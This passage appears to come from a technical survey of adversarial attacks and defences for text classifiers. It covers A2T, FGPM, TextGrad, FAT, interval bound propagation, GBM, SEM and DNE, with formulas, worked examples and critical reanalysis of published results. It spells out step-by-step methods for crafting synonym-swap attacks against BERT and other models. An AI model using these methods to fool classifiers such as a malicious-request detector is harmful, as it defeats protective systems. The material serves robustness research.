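*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes A2T as the leading method for adversarial training with word substitutions and uses it as a baseline. BERT represents a whole text as one vector, and Yoo and Qi observed that the vectors for a clean text and its adversarial version lie closer together after A2T training. SemRoDe starts from the same observation and trains for this effect directly. It attacks a tenth of the training texts once, then adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the model's vectors for clean texts as a group and those for altered texts.

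The table shows accuracy on MR under three attacks that could change up to 30% of the words. The SemRoDe models were trained on TextFooler examples.

| Attack | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | BERT, SemRoDe | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 21.2% | 18.0% | 37.8% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 51.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 32.6% | 32.6% | 44.6% | 33.2% | 28.8% | 56.6% |
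| TextFooler | 13.8% | 13.8% | 39.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 54.8% |

A2T training gives almost no protection here. Each figure comes from one run on 500 texts, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. But the lack of a clear gain agrees with Yoo and Qi's results for MR. Formento and colleagues did not test A2T on IMDB, where it had worked best. *LimeAttack* (2023) also tested A2T on short film reviews, from MR and SST, and found that it protected BERT less well than ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonym vectors.

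Formento and colleagues also found A2T slower than TextFooler. Generating adversarial examples for MR took 2,655 units of computing time with A2T and 494 with TextFooler. This seems to contradict the timings above, but their A2T run produced about twice as many examples, and A2T's strict filters make successful attacks rare, so it has to attack many texts. If A2T went through all 8,500 training reviews once, it took 0.3 units per review. TextFooler took about 0.6 for each of the 850 examples it produced. A2T can therefore be faster per text and still take longer in total.

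The newer studies mostly use A2T as an attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with and without adversarial examples as 10% of the training data. They report that the adversarial examples significantly raised accuracy under attack. Their final results under the A2T attack are more mixed. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.9% for political bias and from 47.3% to 50.3% for gender bias, but fell from 55.0% to 52.5% for hate speech.

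A2T uses few queries but is a weak test of robustness. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares it with BAE and the genetic attack GAversary against an undefended BERT on MR. A2T used 18 queries per text and reduced accuracy to 59.8%. BAE used 63 queries and reduced it to 36.5%, while GAversary used 133 and reduced it to 19.5%. GAversary also changed far more words and had no filters for part of speech or similarity, so some of its successful attacks may have changed the text's correct label.

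A2T-MLM, without the word-similarity filter, can be a much stronger attack. *WADBERT* (2026), which introduces a detector of malicious web requests, compared it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, another attack based on a masked language model. A2T-MLM had the highest success rate on both datasets, averaging only 7 queries per request on one and 57 on the other. It also had access to the detector's gradients, which the other attacks did not use. Some of its successes may not be real errors by the detector, because a substitute word could remove the part of a request that made it malicious.

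## Choosing substitutions from a single gradient: FGPM and related methods

A2T uses the gradient only to rank positions, then runs the model on each candidate substitute. The same backward pass can also estimate how much each substitute would change the loss. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for swapping single characters and then adapted it to words.

### The first-order estimate

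Let e be the vector of the original word, e' the vector of a substitute, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. If the loss rises or falls in a straight line between the two vectors, the swap changes it by the dot product of the gradient and the change in the vector:

```
change in loss  ≈  g · (e' − e)
```

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and g is (0.5, −1).

| Substitute | Change in the vector | Estimated change in the loss |
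|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| B | (0.2, −0.9) | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75 |

The attack would choose B, which moves the vector slightly less far than A does but in a direction closer to the gradient's. C should make the model more confident in the correct label.

As in A2T, one backward pass gives the gradient for every word, so an attack can score every substitute at every position with about as much computation as three model runs. Testing them all directly would take about 350 runs for the average IMDB review in Ivgi and Berant's experiment.

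### The Fast Gradient Projection Method

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced FGPM, an attack based on this estimate. The name refers to projecting the change in the vector onto the gradient's direction. The dot product is the length of that projection times the length of the gradient.

1. FGPM builds a substitution set for each word of the original text, from the words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings.
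2. It runs the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at every word.
3. At each position, it keeps the substitute with the highest score.
4. It compares these across positions and makes the one swap with the highest score.
5. If the label has changed and fewer than 25% of the words differ from the original, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the altered text, up to a fixed number of rounds.

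FGPM can change the word at the same position twice, but it always picks from the original word's synonyms, so the meaning can't drift along a chain of synonyms.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They used 200 test texts from each of three datasets: AG News, DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories) and Yahoo! Answers (questions and answers on 10 topics). FGPM reduced the CNN's accuracy on AG News from 87.5% to 37.5%, the same as PWWS, while an improved genetic attack reduced it to 30.0%. FGPM was weaker than both against the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, where it reduced accuracy to 17.0%, compared with 12.5% for PWWS and 5.5% for the genetic attack.

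The claim that FGPM is about 20 times faster than earlier attacks is based on total times. Over the nine combinations of model and dataset, FGPM took 559 seconds, while a greedy attack that tests every synonym took 10,358. FGPM was about 5 to 36 times faster than the fastest alternative in each combination. The speed-up was smallest for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, where an older gradient attack was also quick but reduced accuracy only to 38.0%, compared with 6.0% for FGPM.

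Even the smaller speed-ups matter for training. At the measured speeds, attacking the LSTM once on each of the 120,000 AG News training texts would take about 5 hours with FGPM and four and a half days with the greedy attack.

### ATFL and logit pairing

The training scheme, ATFL (Adversarial Training with FGPM enhanced by Logit pairing), attacks the current model throughout training. For a text x and its adversarial version x', it minimises

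```
α · L(x)  +  (1 − α) · L(x')  +  λ · ‖ F(x) − F(x') ‖
```

F(x) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The last term, logit pairing, penalises any difference between the two versions' scores, even when the model labels both correctly. Wang and colleagues set α and λ to 0.5.

Suppose the logits are (2.0, −1.0) for the clean text and (0.5, 0.4) for the altered text, and the first label is correct. The model classifies both versions correctly, with losses of 0.05 and 0.64, and the Euclidean distance between the two sets of logits is 2.05. Weighting each term by one half gives a total of 0.02 + 0.32 + 1.03 = 1.37, three quarters of which comes from the pairing term.

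Each pair below gives the accuracy in percent after ordinary training, then after ATFL. Clean accuracy is for the whole test set, and the other columns are for the 200 sampled texts.

| Data and model | Clean | PWWS | Improved genetic | FGPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, CNN | 92.3 / 91.8 | 37.5 / 88.0 | 30.0 / 88.0 | 37.5 / 88.0 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.6 / 92.0 | 30.0 / 88.0 | 26.5 / 88.0 | 31.0 / 88.0 |
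| AG News, Bi-LSTM | 92.5 / 92.1 | 29.0 / 87.5 | 25.5 / 87.5 | 32.0 / 87.5 |
| DBPedia, CNN | 98.7 / 98.4 | 55.5 / 98.0 | 36.5 / 98.0 | 40.0 / 98.0 |
| DBPedia, LSTM | 98.8 / 98.7 | 52.5 / 98.5 | 38.5 / 98.0 | 45.5 / 98.5 |
| DBPedia, Bi-LSTM | 99.0 / 98.6 | 50.0 / 99.0 | 37.0 / 99.0 | 47.5 / 99.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.3 / 71.0 | 5.5 / 62.5 | 3.5 / 62.5 | 6.0 / 64.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 75.1 / 74.2 | 12.5 / 68.5 | 5.5 / 67.5 | 17.0 / 68.5 |
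| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 74.9 / 74.3 | 11.0 / 65.5 | 7.0 / 64.0 | 10.5 / 63.5 |

Most of the gain comes from training on fresh adversarial examples. Training on these examples alone raised the CNN's accuracy on AG News under the genetic attack from 30.0% to 75.0%, and logit pairing added another 13 points. For the Bi-LSTM, pairing added only 1.5 points. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairing term but dropped the loss on the adversarial text, as in TRADES, a method for images, the CNN scored 29.0%, no better than with ordinary training.

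The ATFL results are suspiciously uniform. On AG News, the CNN classified 178 of the 200 sampled texts correctly before any attack and 176 under each of the five attacks. The network may have learned to treat the synonyms alike. Or logit pairing could flatten the scores so much that the attacks can't use them to choose swaps, and would miss an adversarial example that needs an unusual combination of swaps. A longer search, or an exhaustive one on short texts, could distinguish the two explanations.

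The transfer tests add little evidence for ATFL. Wang and colleagues generated adversarial examples against ordinary AG News models and gave them to models trained with ATFL, which classified 88.0% to 92.0% correctly. But undefended models already classified 67.5% to 84.5% correctly when the examples came from a different architecture.

### Where the estimate fails

Like A2T's ranking, the estimate is reliable only for small shifts. Suppose the loss in the worked example curves, so that the true change is the estimate plus the square of the first number minus the square of the second. Substitute A then raises the loss by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B by only 1.0 + 0.04 − 0.81 = 0.23, even though the estimate for B was higher.

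*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia et al., 2022) provides evidence that this matters for pretrained models. It compared HotFlip with a greedy attack that queries the model, with both drawing substitutes from the same masked language model. On SST-2, HotFlip fooled BERT on 56.1% of texts and RoBERTa on 23.3%, while the greedy attack succeeded on 87.8% and 91.1%. FGPM may have compared better with greedy attacks because it made shorter moves, between close synonyms, and attacked much shallower networks.

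Adding up the scores of several swaps also assumes that each swap has the same effect no matter which other words are changed. FGPM computes a new gradient after each swap, which accounts for the changes already made, but it still scores the next swap on its own. Like the greedy attacks, it can therefore miss a pair of swaps that changes the label only when both are made.

Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced computation during training by using one gradient to choose the highest-scoring character flips and applying them all at once. Their test attack recomputed the gradient after each flip and kept several altered texts as candidates. Adversarial training lowered the test attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, and they attribute the model's remaining weakness mainly to the difference in strength between the two attacks.

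In models that split words into pieces, a one-piece word may have a three-piece substitute. There is then no single vector change to multiply by the gradient, and the later words shift position. The recurrent and convolutional networks in the FGPM experiments avoid this problem because they use one vector per word. Hou and colleagues attack BERT one piece at a time and discard candidates that are only parts of words, which also excludes any synonym that BERT splits.

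A gradient at one text can't prove anything about the others, so certification needs different mathematics. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* both pursue certification.

### Uneven results as a training method

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) used a word-level version of HotFlip as a baseline for their defence, ASCC. Like ATFL, their version penalised differences between the model's outputs for clean and altered texts. On SNLI, they trained a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors, and an attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences. The pairs again show accuracy in percent after ordinary training, then after first-order training.

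| Data and model | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 88.5 / 83.2 | 1.0 / 72.5 | 0.2 / 66.7 |
| IMDB, CNN | 87.2 / 80.3 | 7.0 / 51.2 | 11.3 / 74.1 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 80.1 / 78.2 | 28.8 / 65.6 | 15.4 / 57.2 |
| SNLI, attention model | 82.6 / 77.6 | 30.2 / 66.7 | 9.0 / 58.6 |

First-order training helps in every row, but the CNN's result on IMDB depends heavily on the attack. The CNN scored 74.1% under PWWS and 23 points lower under the genetic attack, so a developer who tested it only with PWWS would miss the drop. The drop is especially surprising because a language model filtered the genetic attack's substitutes but not those of PWWS. Dong and colleagues argue that a local approximation often misses the worst case in training. That would fit the CNN's result, but it doesn't explain why the LSTM did better under the genetic attack than under PWWS.

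Much of the benefit comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from first-order training and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 65.6%, compared with 7.9% when using standard vectors.

### TextGrad: many gradients on real texts

TextGrad replaces the single estimate with a longer search. It gives each position a probability of being changed, and each candidate at that position a probability of being chosen.

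1. It draws 20 altered texts at random from these probabilities.
2. It runs the model forwards and backwards on each and averages the gradients with respect to the probabilities.
3. It adjusts the probabilities to favour swaps that bring the text closer to a wrong label without making it less fluent.
4. It moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. The candidates' probabilities at a position must sum to one, and the expected number of changes must stay within the budget.
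5. After 20 rounds, it draws 20 final texts and returns the most fluent one that fools the model. If none does, it can start again up to 10 times.

TextGrad samples substitutions so that the model always receives actual words rather than the vector mixtures that ASCC searches. In tests on five datasets without restarts, removing this sampling lowered the attack's success rate against BERT by 6 to 15 percentage points.

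With restarts and sampling, TextGrad fooled BERT on 93.5% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 87.8% for the greedy attack using the same candidates. But it is no longer fast, taking 3.65 seconds per text compared with 1.03 for TextFooler. Many of its successes are also invalid. In a small check with four annotators, only 43.5% of its adversarial examples kept their original label.

For adversarial training, Hou and colleagues cut the search to five rounds. They trained BERT on SST-2 and obtained these accuracies. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial examples from several attacks.

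| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 54.9% |
| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 53.5% |
| TextGrad with TRADES | 81.5% | 55.9% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 51.4% |

TextGrad training averages 41.3% over the five tests, and TextFooler training averages 32.2%. Without the TextGrad column, which favours the model trained on that attack, the averages are 39.0% and 36.3%. TextGrad training then has only a small advantage over TextFooler training, and its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points lower. Mislabelled training examples probably contribute to the lower clean accuracy, as they may with A2T-MLM.

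TRADES slightly improved the average here but gave Wang and colleagues' networks no protection. That failure may therefore be due to that particular loss function or those models, rather than to a general difference between images and text.

### One step without any substitutes

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, object that methods such as ATFL assume the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Their method, FAT, uses no synonym sets. It shifts the vectors of all the words in a text at once, in the direction that raises the loss:

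```
δ  =  δ₀  +  0.2 · g / ‖g‖₂
```

Here δ is the shift, δ₀ is a small random starting shift, and g is the gradient at δ₀. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step the same size. FAT gives each number in δ₀ the sign of the corresponding number in the previous epoch's shift for the same text, because Yang and colleagues found that 77% to 97% of the signs stay the same between epochs.

The usual way to shift vectors is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. With five steps, each text needs six backward passes per epoch, five for the shift and one for the training update. FAT needs only two passes, so it can train for 30 epochs in the time PGD takes for 10. The next table gives BERT's accuracy after ordinary, PGD and FAT training. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

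| Data | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.0 / 95.0 / 95.0 | 24.5 / 26.3 / 70.8 | 20.3 / 21.3 / 55.1 |
| AG News | 94.9 / 94.8 / 95.1 | 20.5 / 37.2 / 62.3 | 6.5 / 32.8 / 48.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 / 90.6 / 91.1 | 5.3 / 28.1 / 48.3 | 3.5 / 24.0 / 33.0 |

These are large gains with no loss of clean accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate their cause. The signs of single-step and multi-step shifts agree in over 90% of dimensions, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain a 44-point difference on IMDB. Starting from the previous epoch's signs adds only 3.5 points on that dataset. Longer training is a more likely explanation, but Yang and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary model trained for 30 epochs. They also took the ordinary and PGD figures from another paper, so differences in the test set-up could contribute to the gains.

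FAT also improves BERT's accuracy under GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise a probability distribution over possible words. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB, from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News and from 16.3% to 42.3% on QNLI. Flooding-X, a defence that keeps the training loss from reaching zero and generates no adversarial examples, did better on QNLI, at 47.8%.

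## Representing a word's synonyms as a region: balls, boxes and convex hulls

HotFlip and FGPM use gradients to choose among actual words. Other defences replace the list of synonyms with a continuous region of embedding space that contains all the synonyms' vectors. Training can then follow the gradient to a damaging point in the region without checking whether a word lies there. It can also compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole region, which covers every combination of substitutes. Jia and colleagues could not have found such a bound by checking every allowed version of each review, because the median IMDB review in their experiments had 10^31 versions and the maximum was 10^271.

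### Three shapes

An L2 ball contains every point within a fixed straight-line distance of the original word's vector. An axis-aligned box contains every point whose value in each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest values found in the substitution set for that coordinate. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the vectors in the substitution set and is the smallest convex region that includes those vectors.

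Suppose the original word is at (0, 0) and its two synonyms are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table's last column gives the highest output of a neuron that adds the two coordinates.

| Region | Area | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Hull: the triangle between the three words | 2 | 2 |
| Box: a square with sides of length 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ball of radius 2 around the original word | 12.6 | 2.8 |

The true worst case is 2, which the neuron reaches at either synonym. The hull gives exactly this value because a linear function over a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is a word. The box also includes (2, 2), which combines the shifts towards both synonyms. The ball needs a radius of at least 2 to contain either synonym, so it extends just as far in directions where there are none, such as towards (−2, 0).

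The difference between hull and box grows with the number of dimensions. A word and its eight synonyms are nine points, so their hull spans at most eight dimensions, even in a 300-dimensional space. Their box extends in every dimension where the nine vectors differ, usually all 300. It then has 2^300 corners, or about 2 × 10^90, and at most nine of them are words.

Most of this extra space affects the network's output. Suppose a word has one synonym, whose vector differs from its own by 0.1 in each of 300 dimensions, and a neuron's weights are a random mix of +1 and −1. Swapping the words changes the neuron's output by a sum of 300 terms, each +0.1 or −0.1. These mostly cancel out, so the typical change is about 1.7. Within the box, each dimension can vary independently, so the highest and lowest outputs differ by 30.

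Dong and colleagues compared defences based on each shape. An LSTM on IMDB kept 20.1% accuracy under the genetic attack after training with a ball and 64.7% after training with boxes. For a CNN, the figures were 36.7% and 75.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the ball method trained on shifts it found using gradients, while the box method trained on a calculated limit. Dong and colleagues' own defence, ASCC, searches the convex hull and did better than both.

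### Interval bound propagation by hand

Boxes remain useful because they make the calculation simple. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box through a network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. For a linear neuron with weights a and bias b, and inputs between l and u:

```
centre  =  a · (l + u)/2  +  b
radius  =  |a| · (u − l)/2
output lies between  centre − radius  and  centre + radius
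```

In the two-dimensional example, both inputs lie between 0 and 2. The network has two neurons, A = x₁ + x₂ and B = x₁ − x₂, and B passes through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The final score is A − B + 1, and a score above zero means "positive".

| | A | B after ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synonym (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Synonym (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
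| IBP interval | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 5 |

All three words get a positive score, so no substitution can change the label. IBP can't certify this, because its lower limit is −1. That limit assumes A = 0 and B = 2, but no word gives both values, since A is 0 only for the original word and B is 2 only for the first synonym. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't record which values occur together. A failed certificate therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists, though a successful one rules them out.

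### Training for a certificate

Jia and colleagues trained networks to make these intervals narrow. Their loss combines the ordinary loss on the clean text with IBP's upper limit on the loss over all allowed texts:

```
(1 − κ) · L(x)  +  κ · L_upper(x)
```

In the small network, the score of −1 gives an upper limit of 1.31 on the loss, but the highest loss for any of the three words is only 0.31. Minimising the limit pushes the network towards weights that bring the two figures closer together.

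Two design choices improved certified accuracy. Training begins with each box shrunk to the original word and gradually expands it to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the CNN's certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also passes each word vector through a learned layer before drawing the box, so it can rearrange the vectors until a box fits the synonyms closely. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, no CNN reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

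Jia and colleagues also worked out intervals for multiplication and softmax, so they could certify LSTMs and attention models. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true accuracy under the worst allowed substitutions, and accuracy under the genetic attack is an upper limit. Each pair in the table gives the two limits in percent.

| Data and model | Ordinary training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|
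| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 to 9.6 | 68.9 to 70.5 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.1 to 7.9 | 74.2 to 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 to 6.9 | 63.0 to 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 to 40.5 | 72.7 to 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention model | 1.4 to 40.3 | 72.4 to 73.7 |

After IBP training, the limits are so close that a stronger attack using the same substitution sets could lower the CNN's accuracy by less than one point. For the ordinary SNLI models, the true accuracy under attack could lie anywhere in a range of nearly 40 points.

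Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Each epoch took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, which is modest by the standards of online adversarial training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over 3 hours for the genetic attack.

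### Limiting the number of swaps

Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word that has a substitute. If the attacker may change only a few words, separate boxes for each word are far too large, because they allow all the words to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead built one convex hull for the whole text.

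One convex-hull method starts with the original text and every version with a single swap, each written as one long list of word vectors. To allow up to δ swaps, it multiplies each version's shift from the original by δ and takes the convex hull of the results. With δ = 2, a text with two swaps lies halfway between a version with the first swap's shift doubled and one with the second's doubled, so the hull includes it. The method runs every corner of the hull through the first layer to get that layer's intervals, then uses ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP) for the rest of the network.

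Huang and colleagues tested a small CNN on the film-review sentences of SST. The synonym sets were small, so a sentence had at most 5,136 versions with up to three swaps, few enough to test them all and compare exact worst-case accuracy with accuracy under HotFlip. They also tested typing errors, which fall outside word substitution and give up to 1.4 million versions. Each entry gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip and exact worst-case accuracy, in percent, for up to three changes.

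| Training | Word swaps | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 |
| Random changes | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 |
| IBP | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |

For word swaps, IBP training improves worst-case accuracy over adversarial training by only 1.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points, a doubtful trade-off when the attacker has so few options. For typing errors, adversarial training scores slightly higher than IBP under HotFlip but 47 points lower in the exact test. Certified training therefore helps most when the search space is too large for the training attack to cover.

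The choice of word vectors also affects the certificates. Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary vectors with counter-fitted ones, which made the hull smaller. The share of sentences that IBP could certify rose by as much as 33.2 points, for a normally trained network facing one swap.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In the small network, the true scores span 2 units and the IBP interval spans 6. Another layer would take that interval of 6 and widen it again, because the radius formula adds up absolute weights, which can't cancel. If each layer only doubled the excess width, 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096.

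Jia and colleagues suggest that this explains the LSTM's lower certified accuracy, since an LSTM takes one step per word and a long review requires a very long chain of steps. Huang and colleagues restricted their experiments to networks with few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) later tried IBP on BERT but could not report any certified accuracy because the intervals had become too wide to use. SAFER avoids the problem because its guarantee depends on how often the random versions of a text coincide, not on what happens inside the network.

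### Bounding derivatives instead of outputs

Recent work on LSTMs and CNNs limits how fast a network's output can change, instead of tracking a box through it. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduced the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) in 2025. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input j, anywhere in the allowed input space. If a substitution shifts input j by δ_j, then

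```
change in output i  ≤  sum over j of  M_ij · |δ_j|
```

With limits of 0.5 and 2 and shifts of 0.4 and 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss as a penalty. For a CNN, the entries come directly from the filter weights. The paper also derives them for LSTMs and for S4, a state-space model that processes text sequentially with mostly linear updates.

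*S-GBT* followed in 2026 with the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, which limits the second derivatives (how fast the slopes change). It covers LSTMs and CNNs, though for the LSTM the penalty applies only to the last step in each reading direction. It does not help CNNs with ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the experiments use tanh, a smooth activation function.

The method's stated bound adds a quadratic term to the GBM bound:

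```
change in output i  ≤  sum of M_ij · |δ_j|  +  ½ · sum of T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|
```

T_ijk is the limit on the second derivative. This second-order bound cannot be tighter than GBM's, because M already limits the slope everywhere and the extra term is never negative. If every T_ijk is 1 in the example above, the bound rises from 0.4 to 0.525. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual slope at the original text instead of M. Penalising curvature may still help in training, but the formula doesn't show that it gives a stronger guarantee.

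Both papers describe some of their results as certified accuracy, but those numbers are accuracy measured under attack. GBM's "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the model's accuracy under the particle swarm attack. Certifying a whole review would require combining the limits for every LSTM step and the final classifier, then checking that the label can't change. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PWWS, in percent.

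| Data and model | IBP | GBM | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT under PWWS, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 81.7 / 75.9 | 90.2 / 76.3 | 79.4 / 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 77.6 / 67.5 | 89.6 / 76.8 | 88.4 / 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.1 / 54.9 | 72.8 / 66.2 | 63.3 / 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 54.3 / 47.3 | 73.0 / 67.0 | 66.4 / 88.0 | 58.4 |

In three of the four rows, S-GBT's reported accuracy under attack exceeds its clean accuracy, because the attack test includes only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. The last column is the product of the two figures. The GBM paper describes its test texts as a random sample, with no such restriction. If GBM was tested that way, S-GBT does worse than GBM in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and its reported gain of up to 23.4 points comes from excluding the texts it had already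 misclassified.

GBM's own results are more promising. It matches or beats IBP under attack without reducing the CNN's clean accuracy, and training the Bi-LSTM takes 25 seconds per epoch instead of nearly five minutes. On S4, which had no earlier defences to compare with, accuracy under the three attacks was only 42.6% to 52.6%. The paper also reports 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a BERT-based model, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. The 10.3% figure is the same as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which capped the share of changed words, so the two models may have faced different attack settings.

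### What the regions leave out

Most points in a ball, box or hull correspond to no word; the centre of a hull, for example, is an average of several words' vectors. Training a network to handle such points uses some of its capacity on inputs that can never occur, which probably explains part of why IBP lowers clean accuracy. Including these points also makes certification fail for some texts whose predicted label no real substitution could change.

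The regions can also be too small, because they contain only the substitutes that the defender listed. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a language model removed unlikely substitutes from the allowed sets, so the certificates do not cover those words. Dong and colleagues later attacked box-trained models using PWWS without that filter, and accuracy fell below the certified level for all four architectures they tested. The CNN on IMDB, for instance, was 69.5% accurate under attack, compared with a certified accuracy of 74.2%. If the attacked models were equivalent to the certified ones, the certificate was still correct, but PWWS used words that it didn't cover.

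### Giving synonyms the same code

Wang and colleagues' Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) shrinks the region to a single point. It replaces a word and its synonyms with the same code, then trains the classifier in the ordinary way. Substituting one word for another with the same code leaves the classifier's input unchanged.

1. SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word.
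2. If a word has no code yet, it takes the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none does, the word becomes its own code.
3. SEM then gives that code to all the word's synonyms that still lack one.

Codes can spread along chains of synonyms. Suppose "film" and "photograph" are both close enough to "picture" to count as its synonyms, but not close enough to each other. If "film" is encoded first, "picture" gets the same code, and "photograph" later gets that code from "picture", so the classifier can no longer distinguish "film" from "photograph".

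Jia and colleagues found that following every chain to its end would merge "good" with "bad". SEM stops earlier because many common words get codes of their own before it reaches the rarer words between them. But some neighbouring words end up with different codes, so an attacker can still gain by swapping them. When Wang and colleagues went through the vocabulary in random order, clean accuracy hardly changed but robustness was much worse.

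The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PWWS, in percent. The attack and both defences took their synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors.

| Data and model | Ordinary | IBP | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7 / 4.4 | 78.6 / 72.5 | 86.8 / 71.1 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 / 2.2 | 79.5 / 70.0 | 86.8 / 77.3 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 / 40.7 | – | 89.5 / 89.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 68.4 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 61.0 | 65.8 / 52.6 |
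| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6 / 21.1 | 51.2 / 30.0 | 69.0 / 54.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 77.7 / 34.3 | – | 76.2 / 66.8 |

SEM loses at most 2.8 points of clean accuracy here, while IBP loses up to 20. IBP is still more accurate under attack with CNNs, particularly on Yahoo! Answers. SEM also works with BERT, since it changes only the input. But its accuracy under attack depends on which synonyms the attacker uses. In the GBM paper's tests, where PWWS took its synonyms from WordNet, SEM kept 62.2% accuracy with a CNN on IMDB, about 9 points less than in the table.

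To test whether merging words loses important distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary words from the dictionary. An ordinary CNN lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, and they concluded that the concern was minor. But a news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so the test is weak evidence about tasks where one word decides the answer. In natural language inference, a classifier that gives "girl" and "kid" the same code can't learn, even with more training data, that "a kid is playing" doesn't imply "a girl is playing".

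## DNE: random sampling and search inside the convex hull

A convex hull fits a word's synonyms more closely than a box does, but it is difficult to pass through a deep network. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) instead trains the network on individual points in the hull, drawing some at random and finding others by following the gradient. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in the preprint *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. They published a revised version, with somewhat different results, as *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2021).

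1. For each word in a training text, DNE draws random weights for the word, its synonyms and their synonyms. The weights are never negative and add up to one.
2. It replaces the word's vector with the weighted average of all these vectors. Doing this at every position gives a "virtual sentence", which usually matches no real text.
3. It adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the model's loss, three times in a row.
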